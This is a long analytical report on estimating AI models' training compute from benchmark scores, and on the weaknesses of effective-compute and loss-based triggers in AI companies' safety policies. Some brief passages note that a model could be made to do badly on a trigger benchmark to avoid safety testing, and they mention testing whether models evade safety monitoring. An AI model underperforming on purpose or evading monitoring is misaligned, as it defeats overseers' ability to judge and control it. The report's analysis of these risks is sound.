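The database documentation defines three levels of confidence, each a 90% interval around the recorded value. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. The table converts these intervals into the chance that a model's true compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The conversion assumes that errors follow a normal distribution on the log scale and uses no other evidence about the model.

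| Model | Imputed compute (FLOP) | Chance above 10²⁵ if the band is a factor of 3 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 76% | 63% | 59% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 76% | 63% | 59% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 88% | 71% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 97% | 82% | 73% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 97% | 82% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 98% | 83% | 74% |
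| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | over 99% | 91% | 81% |

For Gemini 1.5 Pro, even the narrowest band, 5.3 × 10²⁴ to 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, includes the 10²⁵ line. If the band extends a factor of 10 in each direction, an estimate would have to reach 10²⁶ FLOP for the whole band to lie above the line, and none of the seven estimates does.

The list labels all seven figures "low-precision", which is not one of the documentation's three terms. Epoch's accuracy test suggests that the middle term fits best. When Epoch held out models with known compute, its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0, which is too wide for "confident". The largest published error was for DeepSeek-V2, which Epoch estimated at 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 1.0 × 10²⁴.

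Errors of this size can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. Five of the held-out models used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, but the method placed two of them above it. It estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Qwen2.5-72B instead of 7.9 × 10²⁴, and 2.0 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3-70B instead of 6.3 × 10²⁴. Only one held-out model, Llama 3.1-405B, used more than 10²⁵. Its two estimates, 2.6 × 10²⁵ and 4.6 × 10²⁵, were fairly close to the true 3.8 × 10²⁵, but one model is weak evidence of the method's accuracy above 10²⁵, where Epoch placed all seven undisclosed models.

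Other evidence can narrow the range. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". If that means $30 million, it would buy about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming Nvidia H100 chips cost $2 per hour each and run at 40% of their peak speed. That is a little over half the imputed figure. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Mistral Large 2, Epoch combined benchmark and hardware evidence into a single estimate. It also listed 22 models that it believed were trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, though it could not confidently rule out that they used more.

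### The back-test behind the method

Epoch AI's choice of a sigmoid goes back to David Owen's 2023 study. In that study, Epoch AI predicted aggregate benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in training compute, with a mean error of 6 percentage points.

GPQA Diamond scores rise 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, so a 6-point error corresponds to a factor of about three in compute. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) reports a steeper rise of about 17 points on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. The same error there corresponds to a factor of 2.3. These conversions are rough because Owen measured the 6-point error on other benchmarks, and they apply only to the steep part of a curve. Both factors are close to the average error, a factor of 2.2, in Epoch's held-out test.

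Owen's study also expresses a forecast's uncertainty in compute. The fitted trend reached 80% on the BIG-Bench collection at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Epoch estimated that being about 90% sure of reaching that score would take 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about eight times as much.

Epoch could predict performance on more than half of the individual tasks with an error below 10%, but its errors on some of the others were very large, particularly on tasks scored by multiple choice. This matters for imputation because it fits one curve per benchmark, and some of those benchmarks are much narrower than BIG-Bench. GPQA, for instance, is a multiple-choice test in three sciences.

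The back-test was also easier than the real task in that it used scaled compute, which corrects for a poor balance between parameters and data. For an undisclosed model, that balance is usually unknown.

### Why imputed figures can't go back into the data

Epoch warns that researchers should exclude imputed values from any analysis of how benchmark scores relate to compute. Suppose ten models with known compute are scattered around a reference curve for one benchmark. An analyst uses the curve to impute compute for ten more models and adds them to the dataset. The new points lie exactly on the curve by construction, so the average squared distance from the curve halves. Compute then seems to predict scores much better, although the analyst has learned nothing new about compute.

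When Epoch takes the median of estimates from several benchmarks, the imputed points do not lie exactly on every curve, but they are still closer to the curves than independent measurements would be. The imputed points also hide differences in efficiency. Epoch calculated the figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by assuming that GPT-4o was about as efficient as the calibration models, so the figure can't be used to tell whether GPT-4o was more efficient than they were.

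The database has a field for the method behind each compute estimate, so users can filter out the imputed ones. A copy hosted by DataHub still had the field in March 2026. But a figure can lose its label when someone copies it. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) describes the same 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o as a credible external estimate, and derives from it 27,777,778 hours of chip time and 9,175.83 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated GPT-4o's training compute at 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (10th to 90th percentile). For that range, the same emissions formula gives about 2,400 to 12,100 tonnes, before counting uncertainty about the chips or the electricity.

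### Differences between developers

Because a compute threshold in law concerns raw compute, differences in efficiency between developers matter a good deal here. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how far developers differ. They collected MMLU-Pro scores and training compute for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, leaving out reasoning models, and fitted

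logit(score) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + residual

The period effect captures progress that all developers share. The developer effect captures a company's lasting advantage, and the residual is what remains for each model. Dividing any of these terms by 0.79 converts it to orders of magnitude of compute.

Compute explained 32% of the differences in performance, company effects explained 14–18%, and about 47% was unexplained. The company effects correspond to large differences in compute efficiency. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently.

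The published coefficients imply a factor of about 10 for OpenAI and about 5 for Meta, so a reference curve based on Meta's models would overstate OpenAI's compute roughly twofold. Dividing by two would not be a reliable correction, because the standard error on OpenAI's effect alone is nearly 0.9 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 7.5. The data also rely on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai for large proprietary models. Mertens and colleagues found the same broad patterns when they repeated the analysis without those 16 models, but that check cannot establish whether OpenAI's factor is right.

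Even if a company's average efficiency were known exactly, its models' compute could only be estimated within a wide range. On MMLU-Pro, after the adjustment for developer and period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as compute-efficient as models at the 10th. If these differences are roughly normal on the log scale, a compute estimate from a single score has a 90% interval of about a factor of 11 in either direction. On MATH Level 5 the gap was 186-fold, which gives a factor of about 29. Epoch's held-out errors were much smaller, probably because it combined several benchmarks and chose calibration models of similar efficiency. Its test also covered only a handful of well-known models, while the 809 include many small and specialised ones.

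### Three figures for GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025 without disclosing its training compute, and the available estimates differ by a factor of about 60. Epoch lists 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, apparently estimated from benchmark scores. Mertens and colleagues use 10^27.6, or about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Hardware evidence points to a value in between. In its analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch estimated that the company used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and large training runs typically achieve 30–50% of that. The low values together give 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the high values give 7 × 10²⁶.

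OpenAI's budget makes the highest estimate, 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, hard to believe. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, that much compute would cost about $5.6 billion. Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on all its research and training compute in 2024. Cheaper chips or lower-precision arithmetic would reduce the cost, but a single run would still have taken an implausibly large share of that spending.

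The imputed figure looks too low, since it falls below the hardware range. One possible reason is that GPT-4.5 scored lower for its compute than the calibration models did. Another is that its scores were near the ceilings of some benchmarks. For GPT-4.5's successor, the same method would have given too high an estimate.

### GPT-5 and reinforcement learning

Any reference curve that rises with compute gives the higher-scoring model a larger compute estimate. GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-4.5 very likely used more training compute. Estimating compute from scores on those tasks would therefore put the two models in the wrong order.

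Epoch attributes this to OpenAI putting more effort into post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to use reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch estimates that these techniques can cut the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance to roughly a tenth.

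In Epoch's illustration, a developer once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training to reach a certain level of performance. With the new techniques, the developer needs only $20 million of pretraining and the same amount of post-training. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million, so a curve fitted to older models would overstate the new model's compute by a factor of about nine. Epoch says the tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough figure based on limited data and varies between benchmarks. An analyst therefore can't correct for reinforcement learning by dividing every estimate by the same number.

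The extra training adds little to raw compute at first. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reinforcement learning took 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. It can still raise scores a great deal, and it does so along an S-curve of its own. Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to the share of held-out maths problems that a model solved:

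R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning alone, R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness. The base model and the training data stay fixed.

The ceiling on the pass rate depends on the training recipe. In experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters, computing the final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A pass rate of 0.55 therefore corresponds to a specific amount of reinforcement learning with the better recipe, but no amount is enough to reach it with the other. Pretraining compute is the same in both cases, so the pass rate alone is not enough to work out either the pretraining compute or the reinforcement learning compute.

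A curve fitted only to reasoning models might work better, but calibrating it would require models whose pretraining and post-training compute are both known, and companies disclose even less about post-training than about pretraining. The curve would also go out of date quickly. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3. Reasoning models also do more computing while they answer, so a tester who allows longer answers can raise a model's score without further training.

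Training compute is harder to define when a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one. As Epoch points out, it is debatable whether the compute used to train the large model should count towards the smaller one's total.

Epoch did not apply its method to reasoning models in the 2025 list. It included o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without compute figures because it judged that each was probably built on a frontier model and that the developer had enough hardware for a run above 10²⁵ FLOP. It also declined to impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro. That model came out later than the others, so progress in training methods would probably have made the estimate too high.

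### Epoch's current evidence

The documentation still describes benchmark imputation, and Epoch AI's *Changelog*, whose last entry dates from July 2025, does not mention dropping the method. But Epoch does not seem to use it to assign record compute figures to the newest models. A summary on its website, updated in September 2026 or later, still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Extrapolating the old curves would probably have given these models larger figures than Grok 4's.

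Epoch AI's recent work on compute relies more on data about chips and spending. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the computing capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and running their models. Another analysis, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion.

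A company's total compute spending puts only a loose limit on what it could have spent on one model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. Experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models account for much of the rest. Where a company disclosed too little about a model, Denain and Wu gave the model's compute a 90% interval and used 50,000 random draws to carry that uncertainty into their results. For MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02, the resulting cost estimate ranged from $5 million to $51 million.

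*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) estimates a lower bound on a model's parameter count from how well the model has memorised well-known texts, rather than from its benchmark scores. The bounds were valid for all 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models tested, and the study also produced bounds for 21 closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. Converting a bound into training compute would also require the number of training tokens and, for a mixture-of-experts model, the number of active parameters.

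## The fourfold effective-compute threshold and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

AI companies have also used effective compute in their safety policies to decide when a new model needs thorough testing. In 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments on managing dangerous capabilities, called for a full round of evaluations after a fourfold rise in effective compute. OpenAI had a similar rule for increases of more than twofold.

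In June 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and compared it with an earlier model, Claude 3 Opus, on an internal coding evaluation. For each problem, the model receives an open-source codebase and a plain-English description of a bug fix or new feature, and has to write the change. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems and Claude 3 Opus solved 38%, but Anthropic said the new model had not reached the fourfold threshold. Some critics replied that the threshold was probably too high if a model could improve this much without reaching it.

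### Converting the coding scores

A model can't produce a working bug fix by guessing, so a floor of 0 is reasonable here. With a ceiling of 1, the difference in log compute between the two models is the difference between the logits of their scores, divided by the steepness k of the reference curve:

logit(0.64) = ln(0.64/0.36) = 0.575

logit(0.38) = ln(0.38/0.62) = −0.490

increase in log₁₀ C = (0.575 + 0.490)/k = 1.065/k

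A fourfold increase is 0.602 decades, so the gain stays below fourfold only if k is greater than 1.065/0.602, or about 1.77 logits per decade. A curve that steep rises by 44 percentage points per decade at its midpoint.

| Steepness (logits per decade) | Rise at the midpoint (points per decade) | Implied increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 17 | 35-fold |
| 0.79 | 20 | 22-fold |
| 1.0 | 25 | 12-fold |
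| 1.5 | 38 | 5-fold |
| 1.77 | 44 | 4-fold |
| 2.5 | 63 | 2.7-fold |

The value in the top row is roughly the slope of the worked curve for GPQA Diamond, and 0.79 is the coefficient that Mertens and colleagues fitted to MMLU-Pro scores. Both slopes are much too shallow to keep the gain under fourfold, but neither comes from a coding test.

A curve for multi-step coding problems could well be steeper. Suppose each problem takes ten steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the solution. Cutting the error rate per step from 9.2% to 4.4% would raise the share of problems solved from 38% to 64%.

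Anthropic has not published the reference curve for this evaluation. The calculation shows how strongly the answer depends on the curve's steepness. It is not evidence that Anthropic misapplied its policy.

The steepness needed to stay below fourfold also depends on the other assumptions. If faulty tests made a fifth of the problems unsolvable, the ceiling would be 80%, the gain would be 1.49 logits, and the steepness needed would be about 2.5. With 100 problems and independent errors, sampling error would give the original gain a 95% interval of 0.49 to 1.64 logits, so the steepness needed could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.7.

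### Why loss can give a different answer

In an Alignment Forum post criticising the concept of effective compute, AI safety researcher Thomas Larsen quotes Anthropic's definition from that period. Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute needed to train a model without any improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. It tracked effective compute through measures of capability and gave prediction loss on a test set as an example, so it did not have to use coding scores.

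To apply this definition, a company can fit a curve of loss against compute for the old recipe and find the compute at which the curve matches the new model's loss. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is compute. Fourfold compute then lowers that part by 6.7%, a change the company can measure precisely.

But loss covers only pretraining, so a developer can improve a model's task scores without improving its loss, as Larsen points out. One way is chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Another is scaffolding, software around the model that lets it use tools or work in several steps. On a coding problem, a model that can run its program and correct the errors has an advantage over one that must succeed on its first attempt.

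Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Measured by loss, all three have about the same effective compute, so a trigger based on loss alone would not have required new evaluations between the first and the last, whether it was set at fourfold or twofold. These figures don't show how much of the earlier gain over Claude 3 Opus came from post-training.

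Loss can also rank models in the wrong order. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876, lower than o3's loss of about 0.90, yet it scored 137 on Anthropic's index, 12 points below o3. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. In the essay that Faisal describes, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

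Changes in training data cause a separate problem. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Loss on one fixed dataset would have been an unfair comparison because the models had learned from different data, so they used average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks and trained several copies of the models to reduce the extra noise. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had made training 12 times as compute-efficient, and better model recipes 3.7 times. The experiment was tiny by frontier standards, but it suggests that a company relying on loss could misjudge a large part of its progress.

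### Two ways to count the same training run

"Effective compute" can mean two things even when data quality and post-training stay the same. Suppose a developer trains a model with N parameters on 20N tokens, close to the balance that the Chinchilla rule recommends. By the 6ND formula, this takes 120N² FLOP. The developer then trains a smaller model, with N/3 parameters, on 180N tokens, which takes 360N² FLOP and gives about the same performance. A third model, with 3N parameters and 60N tokens, returns to the recommended balance and takes 1,080N² FLOP.

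Each model uses three times the raw compute of the one before. If effective compute is raw compute multiplied by a fixed factor for the architecture, each step counts as threefold and neither step reaches a fourfold trigger. If it is instead the compute a well-balanced model would need to perform as well, the first step counts as no increase and the second as ninefold. The second definition is better for a safety trigger because it counts the whole increase at the step where capability improves. The distinction may have mattered for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic charged less for it than for Claude 3 Opus, which suggests that it was a smaller model trained on more data for its size.

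Whether a better method reaches the fourfold threshold can also depend on the scale at which a company measures it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers in which a mixture-of-experts design might cut compute by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that measured the saving in small experiments would conclude that the design hardly mattered, even though it would reach the threshold by itself if measured at full scale.

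Larsen describes a more extreme case involving the LSTM, an older network that transformers have largely replaced. If the loss of LSTMs levels off at large scale, switching to a transformer could count as a millionfold increase in effective compute, even if the difference in capability is small. Suppose an LSTM's loss falls by 0.01 with each tenfold increase in compute, and a transformer's loss is 0.06 lower. The LSTM would then need six more tenfold increases, or a million times the compute, to match the transformer. Compute estimates based on accuracy near a ceiling are ill-conditioned in the same way.

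Measuring often limits the damage, and Davidson thinks AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, so they compare each new recipe with a recent one at a similar scale. A fourfold threshold counted from the last model tested would benefit in the same way if the company also updated its reference recipe.

### Triggers based on benchmark scores

Larsen mainly objects that companies used effective compute in their policies without saying what they meant by it. A usable definition has to specify the baseline techniques, the scale of the comparison and the benchmark. Anthropic's definition gave an example metric but left the baseline and the scale open, and did not explain how to treat post-training that improves task scores without changing loss. OpenAI's policy did not define the term at all. Larsen also doubts that the concept would still apply to systems unlike today's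 language models. A new kind of system might reason better but recall fewer facts, and it is unclear whether that would count as more effective compute or less.

Larsen proposes basing the triggers directly on benchmark scores. A company would give each new model a simple, inexpensive test such as MMLU or GPQA, and run its thorough safety evaluations after every 5% increase in the score. If Anthropic had applied a five-point rule to its coding evaluation, the 26-point gain would have triggered full testing.

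A fixed step in score also has problems, because the compute it represents depends on the starting score. On the worked GPQA curve, going from 60% to 65% takes 2.6 times as much compute, but going from 88% to 93% takes almost 90 times as much. A company would therefore have to replace the benchmark well before its models approached the ceiling. Noise can also cause false alarms. On a 198-question test, a new model no better than the old one would still score at least five points higher about 15% of the time if the errors were independent. A false alarm is fairly harmless here, since it only leads to an unnecessary round of testing. Missing a real gain is worse, and a longer test reduces both risks.

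A company that wants to avoid extra testing could also game the benchmark. Larsen accepts this but replies that effective compute has the same weakness, because it depends on a benchmark too. A developer could make a model do badly on the relevant test and claim that effective compute had not grown. Kaplan argues that loss can also be gamed, because a company could change its training at almost no cost so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay.

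One reader of Larsen's post asked why companies don't simply use raw FLOP, since the number of operations in a training run is a plain fact. Raw compute is harder to dispute, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its general reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Larsen answered that after a large algorithmic improvement, two models with the same FLOP could differ greatly in capability, and that a good threshold should track risk as closely as possible. Later events support this answer. According to Faisal, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

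Larsen adds that nobody can reliably predict from either raw or effective compute which capabilities a model will have, and that a dangerous one could appear within a single fourfold increase. A proposal responding to the Claude 3.5 Sonnet announcement would partly address this. The company would predict its next model's task scores from its main metric, and promise to review both the prediction and the threshold if the model beat the forecast by 10% or more. A surprising result on a coding test could then prompt a review even if measured effective compute had barely increased.

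### The 2026 debate over pretraining loss

The choice between loss and task scores became a public dispute in late 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers use perplexity, a measure equivalent to loss, to compare models and set shared safety standards. Under his proposal, each company would stay below an agreed limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to go further.

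METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the loss figures that OpenAI published with the proposal. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. A drop of 0.027, roughly the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, would take about 15 months at the old rate and two months at the new one.

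Converting these rates to effective compute would probably make the acceleration look larger. If loss follows a power law, each fourfold increase in compute lowers it by less than the last. The same drop in loss therefore corresponds to a larger multiple of compute in 2026 than in 2023.

The cause of the break is uncertain. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this view, the steep line reflects catching up and need not continue. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post on the same data, also suggests that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

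The blog post notes that loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI introduced its reasoning models in that period, so a trigger based on loss would have missed most of the progress. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish summary of a later METR research note, reports the opposite mismatch in 2026, a break in loss that appears in neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index. METR suggests as a possible explanation that models also differ in how well they use longer answers, which would raise benchmark scores without lowering loss.

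Kaplan's response for Anthropic is close to Larsen's position. As Faisal describes it, Kaplan supports sharing loss data but wants a capability score measured after post-training, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, instead of a single cap on loss. Companies would also test whether models can evade safety monitoring and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results, including those for models the public cannot use.

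## Why newer models seem to use compute better on MMLU and GSM8K

A developer can prepare a model for a type of test without showing it any of the test's questions. For example, the developer can add multiple-choice exercises to the pretraining text, or pick whichever dataset gives the best MMLU score in small trial runs. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, unlike training on leaked test questions. But it raises scores with almost no extra compute, so it can distort any compute estimate based on those scores.

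### The gap at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, which had been pretrained but not fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower set of examples). The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and the newest was from June 2024. The researchers estimated each model's training compute with the 6ND formula.

The analysis divides the models at November 2023 because developers' technical reports began to describe training on the test task around then. The Qwen team added instruction data (tasks with worked answers) to its pretraining text. Stability AI rewrote some of the pretraining data for StableLM 2 to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 through extensive benchmark trials.

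To compare the two groups at equal compute, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted

A = α max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute and r is the score from guessing. Models do no better than guessing until log C reaches c_e, and above that point accuracy rises with slope α. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead in accuracy at the same compute. ε is noise. The fit replaces the S-curve with a flat stretch followed by a rising line, and it puts no ceiling on accuracy.

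Newer models led by 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same material. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems. Both gaps shrank to a statistically insignificant half a point, which on MMLU favoured the older models. Older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, and some rose from chance to well above it.

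The result does not depend on the exact cutoff date. With a cutoff of September 2023 or January 2024, the gaps were 5.6 to 7.4 points on MMLU and about 15 on GSM8K, and fine-tuning reduced them all to 1.4 points or less. A similar pattern appeared in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, and in a comparison by language. Models trained on both English and Chinese text beat those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K until all of them had the same fine-tuning. Release date is therefore best understood as a rough proxy for how much a developer prepared its model for the test.

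A gap near zero doesn't rule out some real progress. In a separate causal analysis, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated that newer models had gained 0.0 points on GSM8K for reasons other than test preparation. The standard error was 3.2 points, so a true gain of 6 points would also fit the data. At the slopes estimated below, that gain would be equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of about 1.5.

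### Recreating the gap in older models

If test preparation explains the gap, preparing some of the older models should reproduce it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues copied each older model trained with at least 7 × 10²¹ FLOP and fine-tuned the copies for one pass over the task data. At equal compute, the copies outscored the untouched older models by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. These leads are slightly larger than the newer models' leads, which would be expected because every copy had trained on the test task, while some newer models may not have. Further fine-tuning of both groups reduced the difference to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

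A classifier trained to tell older models from newer ones, using only their compute and score, was right 74% of the time on GSM8K. After the older models were fine-tuned, its accuracy fell to 52.5%, barely better than chance.

In a second experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the question format instead of the models. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, normally use the "cloze" format, in which the model never sees the options listed together. Bhagia and colleagues' main curves use the same format. With cloze questions, the newer models led by only 0.1 points on ARC and 1.2 on HellaSwag, and neither lead was significant. When the same questions were multiple choice, with all four options listed, the leads grew to 12.0 and 11.4 points. Fine-tuning on the MMLU practice questions, which come from other tests, cut these leads to 1.4 and 0.9.

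Conversely, switching MMLU from multiple choice to cloze format cut the newer models' lead to 0.8 points. Leaked MMLU questions would probably have helped them in that format too, so leakage is unlikely to be the main explanation. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, but these results give little evidence that they knew more than older models trained with the same compute.

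### What the gaps are worth in compute

Dividing a gap in points by the slope α gives the gap in decades of compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not report α, so the slopes here are rough estimates from their plots and list of models. Among the older models, MMLU scores start to rise at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Llama 2-70B, the older model with the most compute, used 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1.81 decades more. It scores about 69%, which is 44 points above chance, so the slope is about 24 points per decade. On GSM8K, scores rise from zero at about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP to about 55% for Llama 2-70B, a slope of about 35 points per decade.

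| Comparison at equal compute | MMLU gap | Apparent compute multiplier | GSM8K gap | Apparent compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models against older ones | 7.3 points | 2.0 | 19.1 points | 3.5 |
| Fine-tuned older models against untouched ones | 8.6 points | 2.3 | 22.3 points | 4.3 |

A curve fitted to the older models would overestimate a typical newer model's compute by a factor of about two from its MMLU score and three to four from its GSM8K score. If each slope is off by up to 25% in either direction, the MMLU factor could be from 1.8 to 2.5 and the GSM8K factor from 2.7 to 5.3.

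Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model for one pass over the maths data, about 200 million tokens, takes 8.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is one ten-thousandth of the compute Meta used to pretrain Llama 2-7B, yet on average this kind of fine-tuning raised GSM8K scores as much as a fourfold increase in pretraining compute would have.

The multiplier also depends on the format, even when the questions and models are the same. On ARC in cloze format, the lead is 0.1 points, which implies a multiplier close to 1 at any plausible slope. With the options listed, the lead is 12 points, which would imply a multiplier of 2.2 to 3.2 if ARC's slope lies between the estimates for MMLU and GSM8K.

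Comparisons between existing models can't isolate the effect of training data, because the models differ in many other ways. Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, ran a more controlled test at Apple. Their method, called BETR, ranks web documents by similarity to the training questions of chosen benchmarks and keeps the top 10% of the text. They trained more than 500 models on datasets made in this and other ways, and fitted a two-step curve for each benchmark. The models trained on text that matched ten standard benchmarks needed less compute than models trained on unfiltered text to reach the same score, but the saving varied widely:

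| Benchmark | What it tests | Compute multiplier over unfiltered text |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | School science | 10.4 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 9.5 |
| MMLU | Knowledge in many subjects | 5.2 |
| WebQuestions | Factual questions | 2.8 |
| Winogrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 1.8 |

Compute estimates read off the unfiltered curves would therefore be about ten times the same model's true compute on ARC-Easy and less than twice on Winogrande. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that filtering helps most when the relevant information is concentrated in particular documents, as facts about science are, and least when a skill depends on language in general. Leaked test questions probably explain little of the gain. In a check on another collection of web text, removing passages that overlapped with the test questions lowered the average score by only 0.2 points.

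BETR's advantage did not carry over to other tests. Mizrahi and colleagues compared 7-billion-parameter models trained with about 6 × 10²² FLOP each. The BETR model averaged 66.5% on the ten benchmarks it targeted, while a model trained on a strong general-purpose dataset averaged 64.8%. On 39 other benchmarks, the BETR model averaged 44.2% and the other model 46.3%. Compute estimates based on the ten targeted benchmarks would therefore rank the BETR model higher, and estimates based on the other 39 would reverse the order, although both models used the same compute.

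In smaller runs, each model was aimed at a single benchmark, and compute was again held equal. MMLU scores ranged from 53.0% for the model aimed at MMLU to 26.2%, close to chance, for the model aimed at Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

### An artifact or a real skill

Giving all the models the same fine-tuning closes the gap by teaching the older models what the newer ones had already learned. The newer models' skill may be real, but it takes little compute to acquire, so it misleads anyone who takes a high score as evidence of a large training run. Someone estimating a model's training compute should try to remove its effect on the score. But there is good reason to count the skill when choosing a model to use as it comes, because a model that handles the required format is more useful than one that doesn't.

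Whether better test preparation adds effective compute depends on the reference recipe. It adds none if the recipe already includes preparation for the test. Otherwise, a developer can double a model's apparent effective compute on MMLU with an afternoon of fine-tuning, and a company whose safety threshold is a fourfold increase in effective compute would have to decide whether that doubling counts toward it.

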